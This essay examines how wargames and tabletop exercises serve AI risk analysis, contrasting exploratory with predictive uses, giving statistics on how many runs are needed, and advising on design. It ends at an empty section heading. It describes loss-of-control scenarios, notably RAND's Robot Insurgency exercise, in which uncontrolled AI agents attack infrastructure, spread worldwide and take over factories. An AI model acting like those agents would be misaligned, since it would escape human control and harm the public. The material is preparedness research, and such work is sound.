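# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises for AI Risk Analysis: Exploration and Prediction

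## What wargames and tabletop exercises are, and the two uses made of them

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis, and those decisions change what happens next. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scripted crisis, and their decisions may or may not change its course. "Exercise" is the general word for both, and a run is one group playing an exercise from start to finish. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries. Emergency services, companies and government departments use both kinds of exercise, and more recently people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used them too. The crises in AI exercises include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and large cyberattacks carried out with AI.

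Some organisers run wargames and tabletop exercises to find out how a plan could fail, and others to predict what will happen. These two uses call for different designs and support different claims, though the events can look alike to someone in the room.

### The parts of an exercise

One example is the Sigma games, ten exercises on the conflict in Southeast Asia that the Pentagon ran between 1962 and 1967. Speakers at *To War or Not to War* (2024), a Hoover Institution panel on the series, described how such a game ran.

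An exercise begins with a question, which the sponsor (the official or executive who commissions it) must settle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists eleven steps in designing an analytical game. The first is to state the question and the second is to decide how to use the answer, while the scenario comes sixth. A scenario is the invented situation given to the players, together with its assumptions. In the Sigma games, it set out the difficulties facing each government at the start of play.

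The players then take roles. The first Sigma game of 1964 had a blue team for the United States and South Vietnam, a red team for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and a yellow team for communist China. Players across the series included people who would shape the real policy, such as the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the CIA, John McCone. A team's move is what it decides to do in a round. The Sigma teams wrote theirs as messages listing military and political actions.

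Organisers can also introduce new information or events during play, called injects, such as a leaked document or a second power failure. Injects keep a game focused on its question, but the Ministry of Defence warns against scripting so much that the players' choices stop mattering.

Somebody must then decide what the moves lead to, which is called adjudication. Adjudication is rigid when fixed rules determine the result and free when an umpire uses judgement. Many games mix the two by letting the umpire overrule the rules' result. In the Sigma games, a control team of experts assessed the moves, updated the scenario and asked for another round. A game usually covered two to four months of imagined time.

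At the end everyone met to discuss the outcome. In one of these sessions a participant, probably the Air Force general Curtis LeMay, talked of bombing North Vietnam into the Stone Age. The last product is the after-action report, a written account of what happened and what the organisers conclude. In American civilian practice, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) codifies in its *HSEEP manual* (2020), the report is accompanied by an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. The Ministry of Defence advises gathering material for the report by logging lessons throughout play, because participants have forgotten them by the end.

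### Wargames and their neighbours

Several other methods put an imagined crisis in front of people, and writers on AI use the names loosely. Two tests separate them.

| Method | Do people decide while it runs? | Do their decisions change what follows? |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Yes | Yes |
| Tabletop exercise | Yes, in discussion | Sometimes |
| Computer simulation | No; a program works out the result | There are none to respond to |
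| Red-teaming | Yes; they look for weaknesses in a plan or system | Not necessarily; nobody has to reply to the attack |
| Written scenario | No; the author has already decided | No |

Not every definition of a wargame includes the first test. NATO defines a war game as a simulation of a military operation with specific rules, data and procedures, so a computer model running without players would qualify. For this reason, the Ministry of Defence departs from NATO's definition and includes the players' decisions in its own. Wargames can still use simulations, such as a model or a table of results, to work out what a move leads to. Simulations are also easier to repeat than a game with thirty busy officials.

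Tabletop exercises are harder to classify. According to the *HSEEP manual*, players in a tabletop exercise work through a list of problems from a facilitator, whereas a game explores the consequences of the players' decisions. The distinction is less clear in practice. In the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, a guide for emergency planners, the organisers of a tabletop exercise work the players' decisions into the scenario as it unfolds. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* allows the designers of a game to script the consequences beforehand. Whether an event is called a game or a tabletop exercise therefore may not show how much the players' decisions affect what happens.

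What organisers can learn from an exercise therefore depends partly on whether a bad decision changes what happens next. If the next inject arrives regardless, they can learn how people respond at each scripted point, but not how one side's response provokes the other's, which may account for most of what happens in a crisis between rivals.

Red-teaming means having independent people attack a plan and its underlying assumptions. (In AI companies, the word more often means trying to make a model do what its developer forbids.) The Ministry of Defence treats red-teaming and wargaming as related methods. A red team can use a wargame, and a wargame can bring in a red team to challenge the players. A written scenario has no players, so readers who disagree with a step in the story can't change what follows.

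### A short history

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for a game representing tactical manoeuvres, called *Kriegsspiel* (war game). In 1824 they demonstrated it to the chief of the general staff, General von Müffling, who recommended it to the whole army. Other countries copied the technique, and by 1884 it had reached the United States, where the Navy took it up with particular energy.

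In 1905 the British Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months running a wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were in operation by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before Britain and Belgium could organise a response. The Ministry of Defence credits the game with changing the mobilisation and transport plans. It helped that one of the game's architects had the results raised in Parliament.

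Between the world wars, the US Naval War College gamed a Pacific war against Japan many times, and Admiral Nimitz later claimed that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. The college improved its rules using the fleet's live tests of how accurately aircraft could hit ships, and those rules in turn helped the umpires of exercises at sea.

In the 1950s, analysts at RAND, a research institute in California, developed political games. Teams played governments in order to study what leaders would decide. The Sigma games came out of this tradition. Their players were senior enough to act on what they learned, but the Hoover Institution speakers found little sign that the games had influenced American policy in Vietnam.

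Civilian emergency exercises have a separate history. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first published its exercise doctrine in 2002, according to the preface of the 2007 edition, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I*. The doctrine now covers everything from seminars to full-scale exercises that deploy real people and equipment. Its purpose differs from that of the Prussian game. Evaluators compare performance with set objectives, record strengths and gaps, and assign someone to close the gaps. AI exercises share much of their vocabulary with this doctrine, including "tabletop" and "after-action report".

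### Exploration and prediction

The two uses differ in the kind of conclusion the organiser hopes to draw. In exploratory use, the organiser looks for possibilities, questions nobody had asked, and above all failure modes, the specific ways in which a plan, institution or safeguard breaks down. A typical conclusion is "this plan can fail in this way", with no claim about how likely that is. In predictive use, the organiser hopes to conclude that "this will happen with probability *p*", or simply that "this will happen".

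Grierson's transport problem is an exploratory finding, and the Admiralty could check it by counting ships, without believing anything else about the game. A Russian game of 1902–03 produced a similar warning. The players concluded that Japan could best defeat the Russian fleet in the Far East by attacking it at anchor without a declaration of war. This warning deserved precautions even without an estimate of how likely such an attack was. The admiral who umpired the game appears to have ignored the report, and in February 1904 Japan attacked Port Arthur in that way.

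The Sigma games can be read as exploration or as prediction. In the 1962 game and again in later ones, players who tried bombing and gradual escalation ended up in a long war that they could not contain. The exploratory claim that this strategy can end in a quagmire is therefore well supported. But the speakers at the Hoover Institution were more struck by the dates. The games had Marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, and the real landing came on 8 March. The match is remarkable, but people picked it out of ten games after they knew how the war had gone, so anyone who wanted a probability from the series would have to count its misses as well.

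In its handbook, the Ministry of Defence explicitly rejects using wargames for prediction. It argues that a wargame can illustrate that something is plausible but cannot establish that it is probable, and that a single run can teach false lessons. However, the Ministry also cites evidence that role play predicts decisions in human conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does, so whether wargames can predict is less settled than its rule suggests.

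A third use is training, which gives players practice but may teach the organisers nothing new. Francis McHugh, who wrote the US Naval War College's wargaming manual in 1966, advised designers to aim a game at either giving players experience or giving the sponsor information. Only games meant to inform the sponsor concern risk analysis.

### Why AI risk attracts the method, and who runs the exercises

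The Ministry of Defence's signs that a problem suits wargaming include novelty, a long time horizon and the presence of several sides. AI risk has all three. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A serious incident would involve the company that built the system, its competitors, several government agencies and probably a foreign power, none of which could give orders to all the others. They might also have to decide very quickly. Under these conditions, a plan can look sound to everyone who wrote it and still fail where their responsibilities meet.

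The shortage of precedents also makes the games harder to umpire. A Prussian umpire knew roughly how far a battalion could march in a day, but the umpire of an AI exercise may have to decide what a system that nobody has built yet could do. The players will experience that decision as a fact.

Research institutes and forecasting groups run some of the current exercises. RAND has held a series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks, and the AI Futures Project has run tabletop exercises on how a race to build AGI might unfold. Governments began with cybersecurity exercises. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, a four-hour event at a Microsoft building in Virginia with more than 50 AI experts, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government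 and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. Participants worked on how companies and agencies would share information after an attack on an AI-enabled system, and CISA planned to use the lessons in a handbook for such incidents.

The US Army followed with an exercise in 2025 and another, AI TTX 2.0, at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the second exercise lasted half a day and brought in 14 senior cybersecurity executives from technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary's AI launched cyberattacks that changed faster than people could respond. The participants had to develop AI tools for the Army's defence, and the Army planned to test the resulting capabilities within 30 to 90 days.

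This exercise may have been closer to a workshop than to a wargame as defined above, since Jamison describes a product to design and no opposing team. Its stated aim was to advance the Army's adoption of AI agents for cyber defence, and suppliers of such tools were present. Such an exercise can produce useful ideas about how to adopt these agents, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the Army should adopt them at all.

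AI companies also hold exercises, mostly out of public view. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what the public and politicians would do after an AI catastrophe. The event they thought most likely was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. Anthropic declined to comment. A spokesperson for OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, and that these scenarios are "not treated as inevitable".

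That describes exploratory use. Many people in the industry also told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, but nothing in her account suggests that this prediction came from an exercise. The planners also assume that the Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. That assumption is part of the scenario, and it would be a mistake to treat it later as a finding. Curi describes no teams, moves or umpires, so "gaming out" may mean little more than a structured conversation. She reports that the planning concentrates on educating members of Congress, with an eye to the laws they would turn to after a disaster. An exercise on how a company can get through the political aftermath will teach it about the aftermath, but learning how to prevent the disaster requires a separate exercise.

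## What a game can show, and what a forecast needs

The person who commissions an exercise has to decide which kind of claim it must support before anyone writes a scenario. Showing that a plan will fail one time in ten takes much more evidence than showing that it can fail in a particular way. Organisers who choose afterwards can pick whichever claim suits what happened.

### The argument at RAND

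In 1964 three RAND analysts, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, argued by internal mail about whether crisis games were any good as research. These games simulated a political confrontation, usually between the Americans and the Soviets, that could end in nuclear war. *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991) reprints the whole exchange. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post on the episode, Levine felt the issues were still relevant.

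Levine's main objection was that if a report words a game's result so that it could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, there is a substantial chance that readers will take it for one, even when the game is no evidence for it. He also thought that playing a scenario through could make it feel probable when it was only plausible, which also matters when the results go into a risk assessment. He doubted that games were even a good source of ideas, because their scenarios departed from present events ("ersatz history") and their players did not share the characteristics of the leaders they stood in for ("ersatz people").

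Schelling defended games by defining them narrowly. A game in his sense has at least two separate centres of decision, and none knows the others' plans, information or past decisions. That separation can produce misunderstanding, bluff and intimidation. An analyst working alone or a team working together can't produce these, because everyone involved knows what was meant. Schelling compared the analyst to an artist who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist already knows where the face is, so he has to show the drawing to someone else to learn how hard it is to find.

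Schelling gave the argument its best-known form in a 1987 essay, *The Role of War Games and Exercises*, which the blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he wrote, that person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling granted that games also make people think faster and let officials try out policies they would not yet propose in earnest. But he did not think these benefits showed that ordinary analysis could not, in principle, reach the same results.

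Levine's worry about readers is still justified. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, disclaims prediction in its account of a game about a nuclear crisis, and yet in the same sentence calls the outcome "plausible, perhaps even likely". It also advises officials to take the implications seriously because these were serious games with serious players. But having serious players doesn't make a plausible outcome likely. RAND's own analysts had large ambitions for games too. In the year of the exchange, Averch and Lavin (1964) reported in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* on three gaming experiments whose aims included inferring what forces the military would need in a crisis. They did, however, consider how escalation in the games compared with escalation in real crises.

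The complaint about ersatz history and ersatz people is weaker, at least when a game is used for exploration. An unreliable source can still produce a true idea, and its unreliability does no harm if someone can check the idea independently, as the Admiralty could with Grierson's transport problem. Organisers will lose some time to false leads from unrepresentative players. The complaint matters much more for a forecast, which depends on players choosing as the real leaders would.

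Jones answered the concern about ersatz history by suggesting that a game set three or four years ahead could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. He thought the quarrels between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, would probably still be there. He was right about both, and within ten years each had led to a war. He claimed only that he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war. His method suits AI less well, because the equipment, a detail in a game about Cyprus, is most of what the organisers of an AI game are unsure about.

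RAND later compared some of its planning games with what had happened. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, attributed the differences mainly to unforeseen policy changes and technologies, too short a menu of choices, and players who retired old weapons and developed new ones faster than real organisations can. The short menu is a problem for Schelling as well as for forecasters, because a player who must choose from a list cannot do anything the designer had not already thought of.

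Schelling's argument is logically sound, but a critical colleague or a hostile reviewer can also raise possibilities an analyst would never have thought of. A game adds an opponent with separate aims and information, who acts on a misreading before anyone can correct it. The case for a game is therefore strongest when the feared failure involves two parties misjudging each other, and much weaker when one organisation may have forgotten something a checklist would catch. Games also don't reveal every possibility. By Nimitz's account, the kamikazes never came up in the pre-war Pacific games.

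### Telling knowledge from garbage

When a game produces a surprise, the organisers still have to work out whether they have learned something about the world or only about their own rules. Rubel (2006), who ran the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, takes up this problem in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. He calls the knowledge a game produces "indicative", because at best it indicates what is possible in a projected situation and which causes might lead to which effects.

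His reason is the kind of problem people use games for. Rubel borrows a scale of problems from the analyst John Hanley. The scale starts with engineering problems, in which everything important is known. Problems with known odds come next, such as where in a stretch of ocean a submarine might be, and then problems whose outcome depends on an opponent's choices. At the far end, people do not understand the situation well enough to say what its important elements are. AI risk is surely near that end. Games are useful there because little else is, but the same lack of understanding means nobody can vouch that a game includes everything that matters.

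Some findings do not have this limit. In one homeland security game, officials from a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not come automatically and that they had to request it formally. Anyone can look up that rule, so the finding does not depend on the quality of the game. Findings like this are the safest an exercise can produce, and an organiser can aim for them.

Rubel calls the other extreme "valid-looking garbage". Much of it comes from artifacts, faults in a simulation that corrupt cause and effect within it. For example, an umpire may consult the wrong table, or players who resent their instructions may stop trying. Players also tend to take more risks than real commanders, partly because nobody dies and partly because they don't have to deal with what would happen after the last move.

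The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 shows how an artifact of how a game is run can shape its official findings. The game's directors pressed the small cell of experts playing the national leadership to make quick, aggressive decisions, which let the American commanders strike first and win overwhelmingly. The official report praised the computer networks that had made such fast command possible. Rubel, who observed the game, thought the unrealistic play of the national leadership had invalidated any such conclusion.

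Rubel's remedy is to treat the record of a game as artificial military history. The analyst establishes what happened, traces each outcome back to the decisions and rulings that produced it, and only then judges the players' choices. An outcome carries little weight if it came from an umpire who needed a certain result to keep the game on schedule. The comparison with history is imperfect because an unexplained result in a game may come only from the dice, whereas a real army's unexplained defeat is still evidence that something caused it. Rubel also would not count an event as a wargame if its record contains only what people said around a table, which would rule out many AI exercises.

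People can also discard a sound finding. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese fleet gamed the operation, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during their raid on the island. The game had done what Schelling thought games were for, but the question was unwelcome because the plan depended on surprise. The planners did not even add searches in the sector where the ambush might come from. American carriers then carried out much the same ambush.

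### Other attempts to say what games are for

Edward Parson, who worked on environmental negotiations, reached a conclusion close to Rubel's. The blog post *Parson* (2007) summarises his 1996 chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, which assesses four uses. He thought games unsuitable for most experiments, because organisers can rarely repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He was sceptical about using them to instruct decision-makers, because that assumes the designers understand the essence of a problem better than the people who deal with it. He saw the most value in using games to prompt new ideas. He considered a critical debriefing essential for this, with players free to question the design as well as the decisions taken. He also saw promise in using games to combine technical and political knowledge, though this had rarely been tried.

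*A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes a three-day exercise in 1995 about climate agreements, in which 25 people formed teams representing the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. The aim was to find options and contingencies that the policy debate had overlooked. The stated goals expressly excluded predicting the future and testing hypotheses. A sponsor who reads such a statement before the event will find it harder to quote the results as a forecast later.

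Computer modellers draw a similar distinction. Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, describes two uses of a model. In the first, often called consolidative, modellers combine what they know into one model and use it to predict how a system will behave. In exploratory modelling, they run computational experiments to help them reason about a system that remains very uncertain. Bankes complains that people frequently confuse the two, although they call for different ways of building a model. A consolidative model is only as good as its match with the real system, so its builders need observations to check it against. An exploratory model can be useful without them, because each run shows what would follow from a set of assumptions. No one has observations of an AI catastrophe, so a game about one can only be exploratory, however detailed its rules.

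In *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, a talk from the Wargaming Network at King's College London, David Banks suggests that wargamers have been both too modest and too vague. They officially offer insights and evaluations of decisions, but their reports also contain narratives, outcomes and causal processes, which are often the most compelling part. The usual way to make a wargame scientific is to test whether a cause works as a theory says it does. That requires strict controls and many repetitions, which most wargames lack.

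Banks proposes three less demanding kinds of study. An analyst can explain in detail why a particular game ended as it did, bring scattered facts into a single framework, or look for a mechanism, meaning how several factors combine to produce a result and what conditions set the process off. Each needs its own design. To find a mechanism, Banks would choose a scenario in which the suspected factors are strongly present, use fairly firm rules, and report the conditions and stages that led to the result. To build a framework, he would loosen the rules and rely on expert players and umpires. He doubts that one game can do all of this coherently, and he describes predictive models as very rare.

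This is more useful than promising "insights", because a sponsor can ask whether a proposed mechanism is correct. However, even a complete explanation of why a game ended badly explains only the game. Someone still has to look for the mechanism in real institutions, and Banks acknowledges that the benefits are more theoretical than empirical.

### How many runs it takes to find a failure

Suppose that a failure mode arises in a share *q* of runs. A single run misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

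1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the failure arises in 15% of runs (*q* = 15%), four runs give a 48% chance of finding it and ten runs give an 80% chance. It takes 19 runs to pass 95%. If the failure arises in only 5% of runs, ten runs give a 40% chance, and it takes 59 runs to pass 95%.

A short series of runs is therefore a reasonable way to find common failures, but it can easily miss rare ones, so four runs without a failure are very weak evidence that a plan is safe. A single failure is enough to show that the plan can fail in that way within the game, and the organisers can then start checking whether the same could happen outside it.

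The formula also assumes that observers notice the failure whenever it occurs. If they recognise it only half the time, the effective *q* falls from 15% to 7.5%, and the chance of seeing the failure at least once in ten runs falls from 80% to 54%. Improving note-taking may take less effort than adding runs.

### How many runs it takes to estimate a frequency

A single run of a wargame can produce a very unlikely result. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small force badly beat a much larger fleet because its player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die about five times in a row. The probability of five such rolls is 0.2^5, or roughly three in ten thousand. Rubel quotes the losing player's protest that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". A thousand repetitions would have shown that the result was unusual, but organisers run most wargames only once.

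Ten runs are better, but they still give an imprecise estimate. If an outcome occurs in three of them, the natural estimate of its frequency is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true frequencies reasonably compatible with that result, is about 7% to 65%. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of 30% would take some 80 runs, and comparing two versions of a game would take even more.

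Zero is also less reassuring than it looks. If an outcome never occurs in 26 runs, its true frequency could still be about 11%, because an outcome with that frequency would stay away for 26 runs about one time in twenty. (This is the discovery formula turned round: set (1 − *q*)^26 equal to 5% and solve for *q*.)

*When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article by the designers of a set of wargames with AI players, concedes that three cases with a few runs each could not distinguish between rival explanations of the results.

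### Why ten runs may count as fewer

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of producing the outcome. But runs of one exercise usually share a designer, a scenario and an umpire, and often some players, so a quirk in any of these will affect every run.

In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND each built political-military games about the Cold War. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in play, while the social scientists held back. A sponsor who saw ten runs from only one group could have become very confident in a result that the other group's games would have contradicted.

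In a hypothetical case, a game has two equally plausible designs. A failure arises in 30% of runs under one and never under the other, so the average is 15%. An organiser who does not know this picks one design at random and runs it ten times. The chance of finding the failure is 49%, not the 80% that the formula gives for a 15% rate, and more runs of the same design cannot raise it above 50%. Five runs of each design would give an 83% chance. For exploration, it is therefore better to vary the scenario, the umpire and the players than to repeat the same game.

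The same problem affects frequencies. If *r* is the correlation between the results of any two runs, *n* runs give about as precise an estimate of the average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent runs. With a modest correlation of 0.2, ten runs are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

Counting how often a result recurs across separate games can also mislead. The Hoover Institution recommends analysing many games together for patterns in outcomes and behaviour. Rubel is wary because he saw a large military organisation give a finding more weight the more often it came up. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and the same experts kept attending, so one person's favourite opinion could look like repeated confirmation. He also imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. In the first, the umpires are studying how well the ship defends itself.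 In the second, they sink ships on purpose to see how the headquarters handles the reports. The navy would learn nothing about the ship by adding the losses together. Pooling can work if the organisers design the games for it from the start. Otherwise, Rubel advises collecting the different problems that each game reveals and ignoring how often they recur.

### From the game to the world

Even a perfect estimate of what happens in a game is not yet a forecast, because every run begins with the scenario already true. For the real world, the calculation is

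P(outcome by this path) = P(scenario) × P(outcome given scenario)

A game can provide evidence about the second factor at most. The organisers chose the scenario, so the players' behaviour can't show how likely that scenario was to arise.

Suppose that forecasters put the chance of a certain AI crisis in the next few years at 2%, and that players lose control of it in seven of ten runs. It would be wrong to report a 70% chance of disaster, because that figure applies only if the crisis occurs. The chance that the crisis occurs and gets out of control is 2% × 70%, or 1.4%, and only if real governments and companies would behave as the players did. With just ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% is about 35% to 93%, which gives a product between 0.7% and 1.9%. If the 2% is also a guess and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the product ranges from 0.35% to 3.5% even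 when the 70% is treated as exact. The sponsor would then learn more from work on the scenario's probability than from another ten runs. The total risk of losing control would also include crises that nobody played.

Organisers rarely choose scenarios for their likelihood, and often they shouldn't. Parson needed a world in which climate change was still on the agenda and unsolved, so his scenarios left out major wars, global depressions and technical breakthroughs. One of them, written by 1995, had governments signing a weak Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Governments did adopt a protocol in Kyoto that year, but the meeting was already scheduled when the scenario was written. The same scenario had a new American administration taking office in January 2005 with the environment as its top priority, but George W. Bush began his second term that month. Both events were in the briefing books before anyone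 made a move, so neither was a result of the exercise.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to occur. A scenario that rests on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, has about a 3% chance of happening as written. An organiser who wants to estimate a probability should define the scenario by the one or two features that matter and let the rest vary between runs.

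The table sets out what each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "This plan can fail in this way" | One run in which it did, a trace of the decisions and rulings that led there, and a check outside the game |
| "We have probably found the common failures" | Enough runs for the discovery formula, with varied scenarios, umpires and players, and observers who notice |
| "This happens in about 30% of runs" | Dozens of independent runs of one design, reported with an interval |
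| "Changing this one thing changes the outcome" | An experimental wargame, with many runs under conditions that differ only in that respect |
| "This will happen with probability *p*" | A frequency from many runs, grounds for thinking that real decision-makers would act as the players did, and a separate estimate of the scenario's probability; for the total risk, the other paths as well |

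## Designing an exercise to find failures

The organiser of an exploratory exercise wants a plan to fail in front of people who can explain why. The exercise needs a plan, a crisis that tests its weak points, players who think differently from each other, and notes detailed enough to trace each failure to its cause. It also needs several runs, because the organiser will want to change something after the first.

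RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, run on its Infinite Potential platform, follow most of this procedure. Girven, a member of the team, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total has since reached the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario about loss of control. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, without preparation, and play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who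 is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

### Starting from a plan and its assumptions

The organiser should start with a written plan or decision, such as an agency's emergency procedure or a company's rule for when to shut down a model. Players can then try to carry it out, and the organiser can see where they have to depart from it. Without a written plan, players improvise, which can show what they lack but not whether an existing plan works.

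The players in Robot Insurgency discussed courses of action that their imaginary staff had drafted, rather than testing an existing plan. RAND wanted to learn which questions the players had to settle, which capabilities they wished they had, and which playbooks (ready-made response plans) someone should write. It chose these goals because it considers the effects of AGI too uncertain for the government to make most of its policy in advance. The government will probably respond to one crisis after another, so it helps to know what officials will ask for.

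This use of an exercise makes sense while no plan exists. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) suggests developing emergency protocols for loss of control. Once an agency has such a protocol, the organiser can have the players follow it until they no longer can.

The next step is to list the plan's assumptions. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* is a guide to a tabletop exercise built around such a list, for 12 to 24 experts over one or two days. The exercise adapts assumption-based planning, a 1990s method for the US Army in which planners look for assumptions that a plan depends on and that could prove false.

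Suppose an agency's plan for a runaway AI agent is to ask cloud companies to isolate the data centres where it is running. The plan assumes that someone can tell that an AI agent is responsible, that the agency can still reach the companies, and that the companies have the means and legal authority to act. It also assumes that the agent is in only a few data centres, and that no foreign government will mistake the shutdown for preparation for war. The exercise should concentrate on the assumptions that could be false and would badly damage the plan if they were.

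The people who wrote a plan shouldn't draw up this list alone. They are least likely to recognise their firmest assumptions as assumptions, so somebody from another organisation should add to the list.

### Choosing a scenario that strains the plan

A good scenario makes one or two important assumptions false and leaves the rest of the world familiar. RAND devised the Day After method for a study of nuclear proliferation, and *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes one such scenario. American plans for a regional war drew on Desert Shield, the build-up of troops in Saudi Arabia in 1990. Troops can't safely gather for months at bases within range of nuclear missiles, and most participants judged the plans seriously deficient when the exercise tested them against an enemy with a small nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack.

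Two years later, RAND used the method to study attacks through computer networks. In *Strategic Information Warfare*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) soon narrowed four scenarios to two, a conflict with Iran over Saudi Arabia and a Chinese move against Taiwan. They compared these on six points, including how familiar the setting was, how many policy questions it covered and how far the threat of nuclear war would overshadow everything else. They chose Iran because senior officials already knew how to think about a war in the Persian Gulf, so only the network attacks would be unfamiliar. In the scenario, those attacks reached the United States, which undermined the assumption that a war overseas would leave the country untouched.

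Molander and colleagues admit that they packed the most severe network threats they had come across into one short period. This makes the scenario as a whole much less likely, but it is acceptable if the organiser wants to find where a plan fails.

RAND set Robot Insurgency only 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and politics were otherwise much as they are today. This reduces the time players spend arguing about the future. But players also had to assume that today's vulnerabilities remained about as bad, although AI that can find holes in a network can also help to close them. In all four runs, some players argued that the country would need AI for its own cyber defence. Designers could run a second version in which players have that AI, and see what still fails.

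### Choosing a format

The right format depends on the kind of failure the organiser suspects.

| Format | How it works | Failures it can expose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided discussion | A facilitator leads one group through a fixed script | Missing information, unclear authority, resources that do not exist | Nobody reacts to the players' decisions |
| Matrix game | Each player proposes an action and argues that it would work; others object, and an umpire decides | Actions by several parties that get in each other's way | The result depends heavily on persuasion and on the umpire's beliefs |
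| Opposing teams | Teams with separate aims and information move against each other | Misreading, bluff and escalation | It needs more staff, and runs are harder to compare |

Millot and colleagues decided against using opposing teams in their nuclear study. Each game might have developed differently, which would have made participants' views hard to compare, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from observing them. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages might have suggested more precision than the researchers could claim. They chose guided discussion, which RAND's AGI exercises still use.

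These are good reasons if the aim is to collect many people's views of the same problem. But the exercise then lacks what Schelling valued most in games, an opponent who can misunderstand the players. In Robot Insurgency, a group could recommend moving forces against China, but no Chinese team was there to respond, and the second turn came regardless of what the group had decided. So the exercise could show that officials would struggle to choose a response, but not what would happen after they chose the wrong one.

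An organiser can start with a few guided discussions, which are cheap, and then change the format based on what they find. For example, if the discussions point to a failure in which two governments misjudge each other, the organiser can build a game with opposing teams around that failure alone.

### Varying the players before the script

It makes sense to run one script with several different groups first, and to change the script once new groups stop adding anything. New players bring knowledge that the designers lack, whereas a new script by the same designers draws only on what they already know. Keeping the script the same also helps the organiser learn who needs to take part. If only one group notices a failure, the difference is easier to trace to the players than if the script had changed too.

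RAND designed its exercises to be short so that it could do this. The four Robot Insurgency groups differed a good deal:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
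| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places. The third group had no principals, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government. If both of these groups expressed a need, it is unlikely to be specific to one profession.

RAND recruited players from government, universities and research institutes, but not from the companies that build and operate robots, vehicles and power systems. Players in all four runs concluded that the government would have to work with such companies to shut their systems down, but no company representatives were there to say whether they could do it or how long it would take.

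More than 170 people, including some from industry, took part in RAND's 1995 exercises on network attacks. Researchers tested the exercise on RAND's own staff first, then on outside experts, and only later on four-star officers and chief executives. This order is sensible because busy senior participants may not come back after a confusing trial run.

RAND made small changes to the Robot Insurgency script between runs to sharpen the discussion. This does little harm when the aim is exploration, and an organiser should fix a question that confuses everyone. But the changes may explain some of the differences between the four groups, so those differences are weak evidence that officials behave differently from analysts. An organiser who changes a script should keep every version and note which group played it.

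### Recording the reasons for decisions

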